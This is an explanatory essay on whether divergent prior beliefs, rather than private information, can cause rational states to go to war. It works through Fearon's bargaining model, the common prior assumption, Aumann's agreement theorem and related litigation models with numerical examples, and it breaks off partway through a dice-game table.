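# Can Different Priors Cause War Without Private Information?

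## How can a disagreement about who would win lead to war?

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, often territory, and could in principle divide it without fighting. Fighting kills people and destroys wealth, so both states would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division the war eventually produces. Bargaining theorists try to explain why states sometimes fail to do so. According to a 2025 essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a side that will clearly lose has reason to give in at once, and two sides heading for a stalemate have reason to negotiate before the killing begins.

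One explanation for war is that each side thinks it would probably win, so each may demand more than the other will give up. The two sides may disagree about who would win because each knows something about its own army that the other does not. But they could also know all the same facts and still disagree, because they started from different probabilities before they looked at the facts, or because they reason with different accounts of how wars are won. Starting probabilities that differ for reasons other than information are known as divergent priors. Whether divergent priors can cause a war on their own depends first on how a disagreement about the odds, whatever its source, can leave two states with no peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting.

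### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, modeled war as a costly lottery. States A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A peaceful division gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A incurs a cost cA and B incurs a cost cB, both positive and measured as fractions of the prize.

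A's expected payoff from war is therefore p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. Similarly, B's is 1 − p − cB. A prefers a peaceful share x to war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers its own share, 1 − x, whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, whenever x is less than p + cB. So both sides prefer peace to war whenever A's share is between p − cA and p + cB, an interval called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, provided that both ends lie between 0 and 1.

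In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither will accept less than $30. Any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

In the model, even a strong state has reason to bargain with a weak one, because a change in p moves the bargaining range without closing it. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) works through the case in which A is certain to win. With the same costs of 20, war is worth 80 to A, so B can keep up to 20 of the 100 even though it would lose the war. The location of the current border doesn't matter much either, because when the two sides agree on the odds, at most one of them can prefer war to that border, and the other would rather move the border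 than fight.

The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake (a dislike of risk widens the range further). The second is that the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks this is more plausible than it looks, since states can add money or link one issue to another, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The third is that both sides use the same p, which fails when they disagree about who would win.

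### When each side has its own odds

Let pA be A's estimate of the chance that A would win, and pB be B's estimate of the chance that B would win. The estimates add up to one if the two sides agree. Each side calculates its value for war from its own estimate, so if they disagree, the two values are based on chances that don't add up to one.

A will refuse any share below pA − cA, and B will refuse any share below pB − cB. A fixed division, meaning one whose terms do not depend on anything that happens later, can satisfy both only if those two minimum shares fit inside the prize. They fail to fit when (pA − cA) + (pB − cB) is greater than 1. Moving the costs to the other side gives the condition under which no fixed division will do:

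**pA + pB − 1 > cA + cB**

The left-hand side is the size of the disagreement, measured by how far the sum of the two estimates exceeds one. The right-hand side is the total cost of war as a share of the prize. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 20 each, the right-hand side is 0.4, so peace becomes impossible only when the estimates add up to more than 1.4.

| A's estimate of winning | B's estimate of winning | War value to A | War value to B | Total demanded out of 100 |
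|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

With estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, both sides think they are more likely to win than to lose, and they cannot both be right. They can still reach a deal, because any split that gives A between 50 and 60 suits both. If each estimate rises by 0.1, no split suits both, because A insists on at least 60 of the 100 available and B on at least 50. In the last row each side is sure of victory, a case that Fearon uses to show how a disagreement can eliminate the range of deals both would accept. Each demands 80, so together their demands exceed the prize by 60.

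Mutual optimism means that the two estimates add up to more than one. The table shows that it leads to war only if it is large enough to outweigh the costs of fighting. Slantchev uses the term only for this stronger condition. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) argues that in models where either side can choose to fight, mutual optimism can occur without war and war can occur without mutual optimism. Disagreement about the odds is one of several routes to war. Fearon shows, for example, that two states can agree exactly on p and still fight if A does not know how much B minds the costs, since A may then risk a demand that B rejects.

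No disagreement about who would win can cause a war whose total cost is at least as large as the prize. Two probabilities add up to at most 2, so the left-hand side of the inequality cannot exceed 1.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 20. A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, B puts its own at 0.7, and the current border gives A 55 and B 45. A expects to get 60 by fighting and B expects 50, so both would rather fight than keep the border, which could not happen if they agreed on the odds. At least one of them must be wrong. If A's true chance is 0.55, war will bring A 35 on average and B 25, less than the border already gave them. Fearon makes the related point that states with conflicting estimates should still know that only one probability can be the true one, and so that some range of acceptable deals must exist. Their disagreement keeps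 them from identifying that range.

The word "optimism" can mislead, because neither the definition nor the inequality requires both sides to be confident. Only the sum of their estimated chances of winning matters. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Those estimates add up to nearly 1.5. If war cost each side 20, Russia would expect nearly 80 from fighting and Japan would expect 30, which together is more than there is to divide. The case illustrates the inequality but cannot test it, because the 20s are invented and no one has estimated the actual cost of the war as a share of the value of Korea and Manchuria. The two sides also had different information. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement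 to what Japan knew and Russia did not, since Japan had far better intelligence and a better idea of how well its own relatively untried forces could fight.

### Where the estimates come from

The inequality works the same way whatever the reasons for pA and pB. Fearon starts from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars usually begin with a disagreement about relative strength. Blainey blamed these disagreements on moods and national feeling. Fearon adds two other sources, the complexity of war and private information, and counts only private information as a rational ground for disagreement. An invented example will help define the terms needed to distinguish these sources. Suppose that A has bought a new type of gun and nobody yet knows whether it works.

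A **prior** is the probability a party assigns to a claim before taking its information into account. A's general staff, raised on stories of how brilliant A's engineers are, has a prior of 0.8 that the gun works, while B's staff has a prior of 0.1.

A **posterior** is the probability a party holds after updating its prior on its information. Suppose the gun now passes a field trial. Both staffs agree that a working gun passes such a trial 90 per cent of the time and a faulty one 40 per cent of the time. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating, divides the chance that the gun works and passes by the chance that it passes at all. A's posterior is therefore 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9, and B's is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2. Both staffs saw the same trial and updated correctly from their own priors, but their estimates are still 0.7 apart, as they were before the trial.

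**Private information** is a relevant fact that one side knows and the other does not. If A had held the trial where B could not see it, A's estimate would be 0.9 and B's would still be 0.1. A could then close part of that gap by showing B the results.

A fact is **common knowledge** if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If officers from both armies watch the trial in full view of each other, the result is common knowledge. If B's spy watches and A never finds out, both sides know the result, but A does not know that B knows it.

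A **world model** is a party's account of how causes lead to outcomes, and it determines what the party infers from a given fact. Suppose both staffs are now 90 per cent sure that the gun works. A thinks guns decide wars, and gives itself a 0.9 chance of victory if the gun works and 0.3 if it does not. B thinks entrenched infantry decide wars, and that a working gun would raise A's chance only from 0.3 to 0.4. A then puts its own chance at 0.84, while B puts A's chance at 0.39 and its own at 0.61. Their estimates of their own chances add up to 1.45. If war costs each side 20, there is no deal, even though the two staffs agree about every fact concerning the gun. Slantchev gives a case of this kind when discussing the sources of optimism. One state trusts its doctrine of attack, the other has developed defensive tactics that it believes will defeat that attack, and each expects a very different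 war.

Slantchev also supplies a way to see how much a difference in beliefs matters. Let there be two possible worlds, one in which A is strong and wins with probability pH, and one in which A is weak and wins with the lower probability pL. A believes with probability qA that it is strong, and B believes with probability qB that A is strong. Putting these into the condition for war gives:

**(qA − qB) × (pH − pL) > cA + cB**

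The first bracket is the gap between the two sides' beliefs about whether the gun works, and the second is how much a working gun changes A's chance of winning. After the public trial the staffs hold posteriors of 0.9 and 0.2, so the first bracket is 0.7. If both accept that A wins with probability 0.9 when the gun works and 0.3 when it does not, the second bracket is 0.6. The product is 0.42, which just exceeds the total cost of 0.4, so the two sides cannot settle. If the gun would raise A's chances only from 0.3 to 0.7, the product is 0.28 and they can settle, even though they disagree just as much about whether the gun works.

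In this model, divergent priors can lead to war only if they are far apart and concern something that matters a good deal to the outcome. An untested technology that might prove decisive is an obvious candidate, and Slantchev gives it as an example of something that widens the second bracket.

### The same inequality in lawsuits

Economists who study courts had this inequality more than twenty years before Fearon's article. Like a war, a trial is costly, its outcome is uncertain, and the parties could save the expense by settling on what they expect the court to decide.

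*An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes 1974, first published 1971) applied the idea to criminal cases. If the prosecutor and the defendant agree on the chance of conviction, a defendant who does not enjoy risk will take a plea bargain, because a trial is then an unfair gamble. Trials become more likely when the prosecutor thinks conviction more probable than the defendant does. Landes notes that only 13 per cent of defendants in the federal district courts went to trial in 1967. This is consistent with the two sides usually agreeing roughly on the odds, though high trial costs and a dislike of risk would also reduce the number of trials.

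Posner (1973) stated the condition for civil suits in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* and called "mutual optimism" a principal cause of litigation. In his version, each party estimates its own chance of winning, and they go to court when the amount by which the two estimates add up to more than one, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds what they would save by settling. With the stakes set at 1 and the cost of negotiating at zero, this is the condition for war given above.

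Posner's formulation shows the role of the stakes, which the war model includes only implicitly in cA and cB. The estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 left room for a deal earlier, but if the prize is worth 200 and war still costs each side 20, war is worth 120 to A and 100 to B. Together they demand 220, more than the whole prize. Their confidence and the cost of war haven't changed, but the same disagreement is worth more when the prize is bigger. This effect is weaker when costs rise with the stakes, as they often will.

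Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives the example of a plaintiff who thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning $100,000 at a trial that would cost him $20,000. He will settle for no less than $50,000. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 50 per cent and would spend $25,000 on a trial will pay up to $75,000, so they can settle. If the defendant puts that chance at only 20 per cent, he will pay at most $45,000, and they cannot settle. Shavell concludes that a plaintiff's confidence does not by itself lead to trial, since a defendant who shares it will pay more. Settlement fails when the plaintiff is much more confident than the defendant thinks he should be. Similarly, a state that everyone expects to win a war gets its concessions without fighting.

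Shavell expects most litigants to hold fairly similar beliefs by the time of trial, because their lawyers know the same body of law and can find out the same facts, partly through discovery, which compels each party to disclose what it has. States have no such process. But discovery only deals with private information, and economists who study litigation came to disagree about whether private information alone could explain trials. *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* sets out how court records could distinguish trials caused by private information from trials caused by differing optimism. As trials become rarer, the share that plaintiffs win should approach 50% if cases reach trial because the plaintiff happens to be more optimistic than the defendant. It should approach zero or 100% if they reach trial because one party has private information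 and goes ahead only when it expects to win.

The early models also had a gap that carries over to war. *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003) reports that later writers complained that the pioneers had not explicitly modelled how each party would respond to the other's different and equally valid estimate. In the example of the gun, A puts its chance of victory at 0.84, while B, which watched the same trial from the same stand, puts A's chance at 0.42. The inequality takes both numbers as given and does not address whether A should keep its estimate after learning B's.

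## Must rational sides with the same information agree?

In the gun example, two general staffs watch the same trial and reach estimates 0.7 apart. Fearon accepts that such disagreements happen and can leave two states with no deal to make, but he denies that they happen between fully rational states. If he is right, divergent priors are one of the ways leaders go wrong, like vanity and panic, and a theory of rational war can leave them out.

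### Fearon's three sources of disagreement

Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might expect different results from the same war. Emotion may bias their leaders, who may come to believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. Because the world is complex, military analysts in different countries may also reach different conclusions about what a new technology, doctrine or tactic will do in battle. Finally, a government may have private information about its weapons, its plans, its people's willingness to endure a long war, or the intentions of a third country.

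Fearon thinks that only private information can explain how rational states could disagree. His reasoning comes from John Harsanyi, the economist who in 1967 and 1968 published a way of analysing games in which the players know different things. Harsanyi argued that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about its outcome. Disagreement caused by emotional bias plainly violates this standard, and disagreement caused by complexity does too, though less plainly. Fearon finds it "entirely plausible" that analysts with the same information would reach different conclusions, but he attributes this to their unequal ability to cope with a hard problem. He calls this bounded rationality, the term for the reasoning of people with limited time and mental capacity.

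Fearon relies on Harsanyi's principle again when he argues that private information cannot explain a war by itself. Leaders know that their own estimates leave out whatever the other side knows, and if they shared everything, he argues, they would arrive at a common estimate and find a deal. He concludes that bargaining itself stops them from sharing, because a state can win concessions by exaggerating its strength and may lose battles by revealing its plans. But if shared information does not produce a common estimate, two governments could honestly share everything they know and still fight.

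Game theorists call the principle the Harsanyi doctrine or the common prior assumption. Aumann (1987) states it precisely in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. He starts with a set of possible states of the world, each of which settles everything that any player is unsure about. Each player has a prior over these states and a partition, which groups together the states that the player cannot tell apart. A player learns which group contains the true state and updates its prior on that fact. Under the assumption, all players have the same prior (p1 = p2 = … = pn). Their posteriors may still differ, because they may have learned different things.

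Suppose both staffs had started with a prior of 0.5 that the gun works. If only A watches the trial, A's posterior rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or about 0.69, while B stays at 0.5. When A shows B the results, B also moves to 0.69. With the original priors, the same disclosure leaves them at 0.9 and 0.2. Fearon also cites a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that agents with a common prior cannot have different estimates if those estimates are common knowledge between them.

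### Kirshner's objection

Jonathan Kirshner, a political scientist at Boston College, rejects the doctrine as an account of how leaders think about war. He argued this in a 2000 article and in his 2022 book *An Unwritten Future*. Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, restates the argument on behalf of classical realism, which explains world politics by states' goals and historical memories as well as their power.

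Kirshner writes that thoughtful and dispassionate experts who study the same rich body of information routinely come to very different expectations. He explains this by the theories of world politics that they hold, often without stating them. Even with all the information that anyone could have at the time, they would make different guesses about what would follow.

Kirshner thinks these theories fail to converge because war is a matter of uncertainty, not risk, a distinction he takes from economists such as Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. People facing risk know the probabilities (anyone can work out, for example, that two dice will total five 11.11 per cent of the time), whereas nobody knows them under uncertainty. He concludes that governments share no single, essentially correct model of war, so full disclosure need not bring their estimates together.

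The observation about experts is plausible but hard to establish in the form Kirshner needs. Fearon's account of the war of 1904 lends it some support. He notes that estimates of Japan's chances varied within the Japanese leadership, and that few people except junior officers seem to have been highly confident. But junior officers and chiefs of staff do not have the same information, even when they serve the same government. Kirshner's own extended example, Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, has the same problem, because the British and German governments knew different things in 1938. A proper test would need forecasters who had demonstrably received the same information.

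A defender of Harsanyi could deny that two experts ever have the same information. On Aumann's reading of the assumption, differences between people's estimates should come from differences in "information and experience". A general who fought in trenches and one who fought in the desert have had different experiences, so they may rationally disagree about a report that both have read. This defence preserves Harsanyi's doctrine but weakens Fearon's argument, which concerns information that leaders could disclose if they wanted to. A government can hand over a report on a gun, but not its generals' thirty years of experience. If experience counts as information, two governments may be rational and completely honest with each other and still disagree.

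Fearon already accepts something close to the claim that experts use different models when he discusses complexity. But Kirshner attributes a stronger assumption to Fearon than Fearon needs. Kirshner traces Fearon's approach to rational expectations, a theory in macroeconomics in which everyone knows the correct model of the economy. Fearon needs the two sides to have the same estimate of who would win, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose that both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.9 when it is really 0.5, and that war would cost each of them 0.2 of the prize. Both would rather accept any division that gives A more than 0.7 of the prize than fight, so they can settle despite their mistake because they share it.

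Different models also don't have to lead to war unless each side is very sure of its own. In the earlier example, A's staff, which believes in guns, put A's chance at 0.84, and B's staff, which believes in trenches, put it at 0.39. With war costing each side 0.2, no deal was acceptable to both. Now suppose each staff is only 80 per cent sure of its own theory and gives the other's theory 20 per cent. A's estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. B's estimate of A's chance rises to 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.48, which leaves B with 0.52. The two sides' estimates of their own chances now add up to 1.27, below the limit of 1.4 for a peaceful deal. In this example, A's confidence in the gun theory has to exceed B's by about 0.89 to rule out a deal. If war cost each side only 0.1, a difference of about 0.44 would be enough.

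Kirshner's appeal to uncertainty proves less than he wants. Two dice players who count the 36 equally likely combinations must arrive at the same odds. Two governments considering a war don't have to agree, but they don't have to disagree either, or trust their own estimates. A cautious government that thinks its chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.8 may plan on 0.4. If both sides do this, their estimates add up to 0.8, and they have more room for a deal than if they had known the odds. Uncertainty makes war more likely only if leaders respond to it with confident guesses. Kirshner calls leaders "rational muddlers", but whether muddlers are confident depends on how people behave and can't be inferred from the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

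Kirshner is right that disclosure need not produce agreement, because two staffs can interpret the same facts using different models. To explain war, he also needs to assume either that each side is nearly certain of its model or that the losses from fighting would be small.

### Is this a dispute about war or about the word "rational"?

Fearon and Kirshner both think that analysts with the same facts can make different forecasts, but they define rationality differently, and archival evidence can't settle which definition is correct. Fearon uses what he calls a strict but standard definition, under which the same information leads to the same beliefs. Kirshner counts leaders as rational if they have a good sense of what they want, can rank their preferences, and choose strategies that make sense given what they know. Both staffs in the example can therefore be rational by Kirshner's definition,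 but at most one can be by Fearon's.

The choice still affects how people study war. Fearon concludes that, in practice, there are only two ways to explain a war between rational states that each act as a single decision-maker. Either they have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. He allows that an indivisible prize could also explain a war in principle, but doubts that it often does. A researcher who takes this list as complete will look for private information behind every disagreement about the odds, and a mediator who does so will try to get both sides to share what they know. That could prevent a war that arises from private information, but not one that arises because one side's military staff expects guns to prevail and the other's expects trenches to.

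There is also a substantive disagreement about whether rationality permits different priors. Bounded rationality is a shortage of time, attention or computing power. If that shortage is the only reason people with the same information disagree, giving both staffs longer to think should bring them closer together. But if the staffs began with different priors and rationality permits both, they could think forever without finding an error.

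### Does rationality require a common prior?

The main argument for a common prior is that beliefs should depend on evidence. A's staff thinks the gun probably works, and B's thinks it probably doesn't. If neither can name a fact the other lacks, they seem to disagree only because they grew up in different countries, and it would be odd to call a belief rational if it depended on that. A theorist can hold this view without having a formula for the right prior, just as one can insist that the chances of rain and of no rain add up to one without knowing either chance.

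Card games fit the assumption well. Before the deal, every poker player knows which cards are in the deck. Afterwards, their beliefs about who will win differ only because they hold different cards. Harsanyi treated other situations the same way, as though chance had dealt each player some private information from a deck that everyone knew.

Theorists also have a practical reason to assume common priors. A theorist who can choose any priors can explain any war after the fact by attributing to each side whatever priors would have made it fight. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* denies that "anything can happen" once theorists relax the assumption. But Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, observe that models with different priors place almost no restriction on how one person's beliefs relate to another's. A historian who blames a war on different priors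 should therefore find evidence of them from before the crisis, such as in training manuals or war games, rather than infer them from the decision to fight.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists do not accept differences in rational people's priors as readily as differences in their tastes. Economists do not call either of two diners irrational for ordering different dishes. In the theory of choice that Leonard Savage published in 1954, the theorist derives both a person's utilities and her probabilities from her own choices. Her probabilities must be consistent with one another, so she cannot think that rain is 70 per cent likely and a dry day 50 per cent likely, but they do not have to match anyone else's.

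Beliefs do differ from tastes, because the gun either works or it doesn't, while there is no fact about which dish is better. One staff will therefore turn out to have been closer to the truth. But the evidence available before the war still might not determine a single probability that both staffs should have started from.

A more radical objection is that the common prior assumption may not mean anything outside card games. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, considers two interpretations of the formal model. In the first, the model records what the players believe now, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on. The priors are only part of the notation, and no one ever held them. Gul therefore finds the stage at which the players have only their priors meaningless, along with the assumption that those priors are the same. In the second interpretation, the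 players did hold beliefs at an earlier stage, before they received their information. Gul calls this "distinctively non-Bayesian" and considers the common prior assumption problematic here too.

The objection is serious when applied to war. Poker players can remember the moment before the deal, but two general staffs have no such moment to recall, because each has always had a history, a training system and a file on the other. The defence that counts experience as information makes this problem worse. The more of a staff's past counts as information, the less is left for its prior, until the prior becomes the belief of a staff that has never experienced anything.

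Aumann had given a reason to imagine such a stage even if it never took place. A player who has received one signal cannot ignore the other signals it might have received, because its opponents do not know which one it got and will act accordingly. Each player must therefore first look at the situation as an outside observer would. This is a good reason for A to consider how things look to someone who has not seen the trial, but it is not a reason to think that A and B have the same prior, because each could take this outside view with a different one. In a 1998 reply to Gul, Aumann again relied on the idea that differences in probabilities should come from differences in information.

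Game theorists can also state the assumption in terms of present beliefs alone. In a model with finitely many states, the players' beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet from which every player, whatever it has learned, expects to gain. If it is common knowledge that A puts the gun's chance of working at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.2, both will welcome an even bet of 100 on whether it works. A expects to gain 80 and B 60, so no common prior could have produced their beliefs. This version needs no imaginary past, which answers part of Gul's objection. But it is less compelling as a rule of reason, because most people would agree that beliefs should depend on evidence, while far fewer would agree that two rational people can never both want to bet against each other.

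Hedoin's working paper, presented in 2016, instead bases the assumption on symmetric reasoning, where each player expects the others to draw the same conclusion from a shared fact that it does. Two armies with rival doctrines cannot rely on this the way two drivers who see the same traffic light can.

### Where did the priors come from?

Savage's rules permit A's staff to start at 0.8, but the staff might lose confidence in that number if it considered where the number came from. Robin Hanson builds an argument for common priors on this point in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). In standard models the priors are common knowledge, so the players cannot have probabilistic beliefs about the origins of those priors. Hanson adds an earlier layer of beliefs, called a pre-prior, about both the events in question and the process that gives each party its prior.

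He then requires a party's prior to be consistent with its pre-prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's paper, explains the requirement as treating the details of one's own creation like any other evidence. Let q be A's pre-prior. If A received a prior of 0.8 that the gun works and B received 0.1, then consistency requires

**q(gun works | A received 0.8 and B received 0.1) = 0.8**

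If things had gone the other way, it would require

**q(gun works | A received 0.1 and B received 0.8) = 0.1**

Suppose A thinks that chance decided who received which prior, and that this had nothing to do with guns. Then learning who received which prior should not change A's view of the gun, so the two left-hand sides must be equal. But the right-hand sides are 0.8 and 0.1. The contradiction disappears only if the two priors are the same number. Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*, shows more generally that if two Bayesians think they could just as easily have received each other's priors, those priors must be the same. Hanson argues that you have no apparent reason to think your prior more accurate than other people's unless you think a better process produced it.

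A's staff could respond that a better process produced its prior. The staff grew up on stories of brilliant engineers, and perhaps people told those stories because the engineers were brilliant. B's staff could respond that A's government made the stories up. Hanson calls this kind of disagreement an origin dispute. He shows that rational parties with different priors must disagree about where those priors came from, but not that they can never have different priors. Historians can investigate part of that disagreement. For example, an army may have adopted its doctrine because the doctrine won the last war, or because a popular general liked it. Only the first history gives the army a reason to prefer its doctrine to a rival's.

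The argument has two difficulties. The first is that consistency requires A to believe that its prior would have been different only in situations where the gun's chances were also different. A must believe, for example, that if its officers had grown up on B's stories, the gun would have been less likely to work. Hardly anyone believes this about their own upbringing. That could mean that hardly anyone has a rational prior, as Hanson can argue, or that the condition is too demanding. The essay on his paper takes it seriously but does not find it clearly right. The second difficulty is that the pre-prior also came from somewhere. If A distrusts its prior because of its origins, it can distrust its pre-prior for the same reason, and at some point it must reason from beliefs it has not justified.

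Even so, Hanson's argument gives a party that considers its prior an accident some reason to doubt it. Suppose a staff officer admits that he would have held the opposite belief about the gun if he had been born across the border, and that his birthplace has nothing to do with the gun's quality. He then needs some other reason to keep risking his country on his belief.

### Priors, models and computing power

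Fearon uses the phrase "bounded rationality" for several ways two staffs can draw different conclusions from the same facts, but it accurately describes only some of them.

Two staffs may differ only in their priors. In the original example, both agree that a working gun is 2.25 times as likely as a faulty one to pass the trial, so a pass multiplies each staff's odds of a working gun by 2.25. A's odds go from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, and B's go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4. A's odds were 36 times B's before the trial and still are afterwards, even though neither staff has miscalculated.

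The two staffs in this example agree on what the trial shows. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a later essay by Hanson, notes that theorists usually assume such agreement when a situation has a natural likelihood function, a rule that gives the chance of each outcome under each hypothesis. A war has no such function, unlike a coin of known bias, so two staffs may also have different models.

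Suppose A looks up past wars in which one army had a better gun and finds that it won 70 per cent of them. B looks up past wars in which one army defended from trenches and finds that it won 60 per cent. A has the better gun and B has the trenches, so A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. Both figures are true frequencies, yet they add up to 1.3. If war costs each side only 0.1, no deal satisfies both. Mailath and Samuelson distinguish this kind of disagreement from a difference in priors. People who reason from models can differ about which events are relevant, but the data restrict what they can believe about those events. A's staff could have chosen a prior of 0.95 even though the record doesn't support that figure. If there had been enough past wars between an army with a better gun and an army in trenches, the two staffs could look those up and perhaps agree.

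Two staffs with the same prior and the same model may still disagree because neither can work out what follows from them. In chess, for example, both players know the rules and neither has private information about the position, but they may disagree about who is winning because neither can calculate far enough ahead. In his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, Hanson studies agents who make such errors and know that they do. He shows that if these agents share a prior and still knowingly disagree, they must also disagree about how biased each of them is on average. They could in principle calculate that bias without private information. He concludes that disagreements seem to be about computation or priors rather than information.

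Fearon's explanation is that people differ in their ability to cope with a complex problem. This fits the chess players, since a faster computer would help them. A faster computer would not help the staffs that started from 0.8 and 0.1, and it would help the staffs that consulted different wars only if they agreed on which wars to count. To class all of these cases as bounded rationality, Fearon would have to show that a staff with unlimited time would discover one correct prior and one correct way to sort past wars. Theorists have argued for natural priors in particular situations, but it is hard to see what the natural prior would be for a gun that no one has fired in battle.

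## What do the agreement theorems rule out?

If Fearon is right that rational sides share a prior, their estimates of who would win may still differ because each side may have private information. Several theorems show that rational people with a common prior cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge, and that under one set of assumptions they cannot go to war over the disagreement. How widely these theorems apply matters for divergent priors, because any war that private information cannot explain needs another explanation.

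### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have different information and don't tell each other what they know.

Suppose A plans to send its army across a river on days 3 and 4 of a nine-day campaign. The river will flood on exactly one of those nine days, and both sides start out thinking each day is equally likely. If the flood comes on day 3 or 4, it ruins the attack and B wins the war. Otherwise A wins. A's forecasters can tell whether the flood will come on days 1–3, days 4–6 or days 7–9. B's forecasters can tell whether it will come on days 1–4, days 5–8 or day 9. Each side knows which groups of days the other can tell apart but does not see the other's forecast. A side's groups are the cells of its partition.

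Suppose the flood will come on day 1. A knows only that it will come on day 1, 2 or 3. One of those days would ruin the attack, so A puts the chance of ruin at 1/3 and its own chance of winning the war at 2/3. B knows only that the flood will come on day 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two of those days would ruin the attack, so B puts the chance of ruin at 1/2, which is also its own chance of winning. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to about 1.17.

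Each side can already work out the other's estimate. All three days that A considers possible fall within B's first cell, so A knows that B's estimate is 1/2. B knows that A's estimate is 1/3, because A would reach it from either of the forecasts that B thinks A might have. But B does not know that A knows B's estimate. B cannot rule out a flood on day 4, in which case A would have forecast days 4–6 and could not tell whether B's estimate was 1/2 or 0. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem allows them to differ.

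The proof works by averaging. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state of some set M, where M contains the true state and neither side could confuse a state in M with one outside it. M is therefore made up of whole cells of A's partition, and also of whole cells of B's. Suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior is a and B's is b.

1. A's posterior is a in every one of its cells inside M. The probability of the event given M is a weighted average of those posteriors, so it is also a.
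2. B's posterior is b in every one of its cells inside M, so the probability of the event given M is b.
3. Both sides calculate this probability from the same prior, so it is a single number, and a = b.

In the flood example, the only set made of whole cells for both sides is the full nine days, because the cells overlap. A's days 1–3 lie inside B's days 1–4, which overlap A's days 4–6, which overlap B's days 5–8, and so on to day 9. A's estimate is 1/3 on some of those days and 0 on others, so step 1 does not apply.

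### Talking until they agree

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied two people with a common prior who take turns stating their estimates and update on what they hear. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate the result that the exchange always ends and that the two people agree when it does.

In the flood example, A first announces 1/3. It would have announced 0 if it had forecast days 7–9, so everyone can rule those days out. B then announces 1/2. It would have announced 0 if the flood were coming on day 5 or 6, so everyone can rule those out too, leaving days 1 to 4. A's estimate is still 1/3, and it announces 1/3 again. B can now rule out day 4, because if the flood were coming then, A would by now be certain of it and would have announced 1. B lowers its estimate to 1/3. Both sides now agree that their chances of winning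 are 2/3 and 1/3.

The first two announcements make A's and B's estimates public, even though each side could have predicted what the other would announce. A's repetition then becomes informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives an everyday parallel, in which a waiter admits to a guest that something was his fault, though both already know it. Neither learns anything new about whose fault it was, but each now knows more about what the other knows.

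Two sides can agree on the odds of winning without learning everything they would learn by pooling their information. Suppose A has secretly decided to attack by the north road or the south road, B has secretly decided to guard one of them, and A wins only if B guards the road A didn't choose. Both put A's chance of winning at 1/2 and learn nothing from each other's estimates. If they disclosed their plans, both would know who would win. They can still find a deal without doing so, because they agree on the odds.

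Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. With probability one, both people need only a single step to reach the estimate they would have reached by pooling their information. Two different pieces of information almost never lead to exactly the same estimate, so each person can infer the other's information from a precise estimate. The flood example takes longer because its nine days are equally likely, and two of A's forecasts therefore produce the same 1/3. But this result depends on people reporting precise estimates honestly. A government that announces that it is "fairly confident" reveals much less, and Fearon argued that a government in a crisis also has good reason to be dishonest.

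### A game that nobody agrees to play

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) treat the decision to fight as an announcement, so their argument doesn't require governments to make honest ones. A government willing to fight must think fighting worthwhile, and its opponent can draw conclusions from that.

They illustrate the idea with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. They then say simultaneously whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and no one wins anything in a tie. Each player also pays a cost c, where 0 < c < 1/6. If either refuses, both get nothing. The table gives Alice's expected winnings before she pays c.

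| Alice's roll | Bob plays with any roll | Bob plays only with 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays only with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
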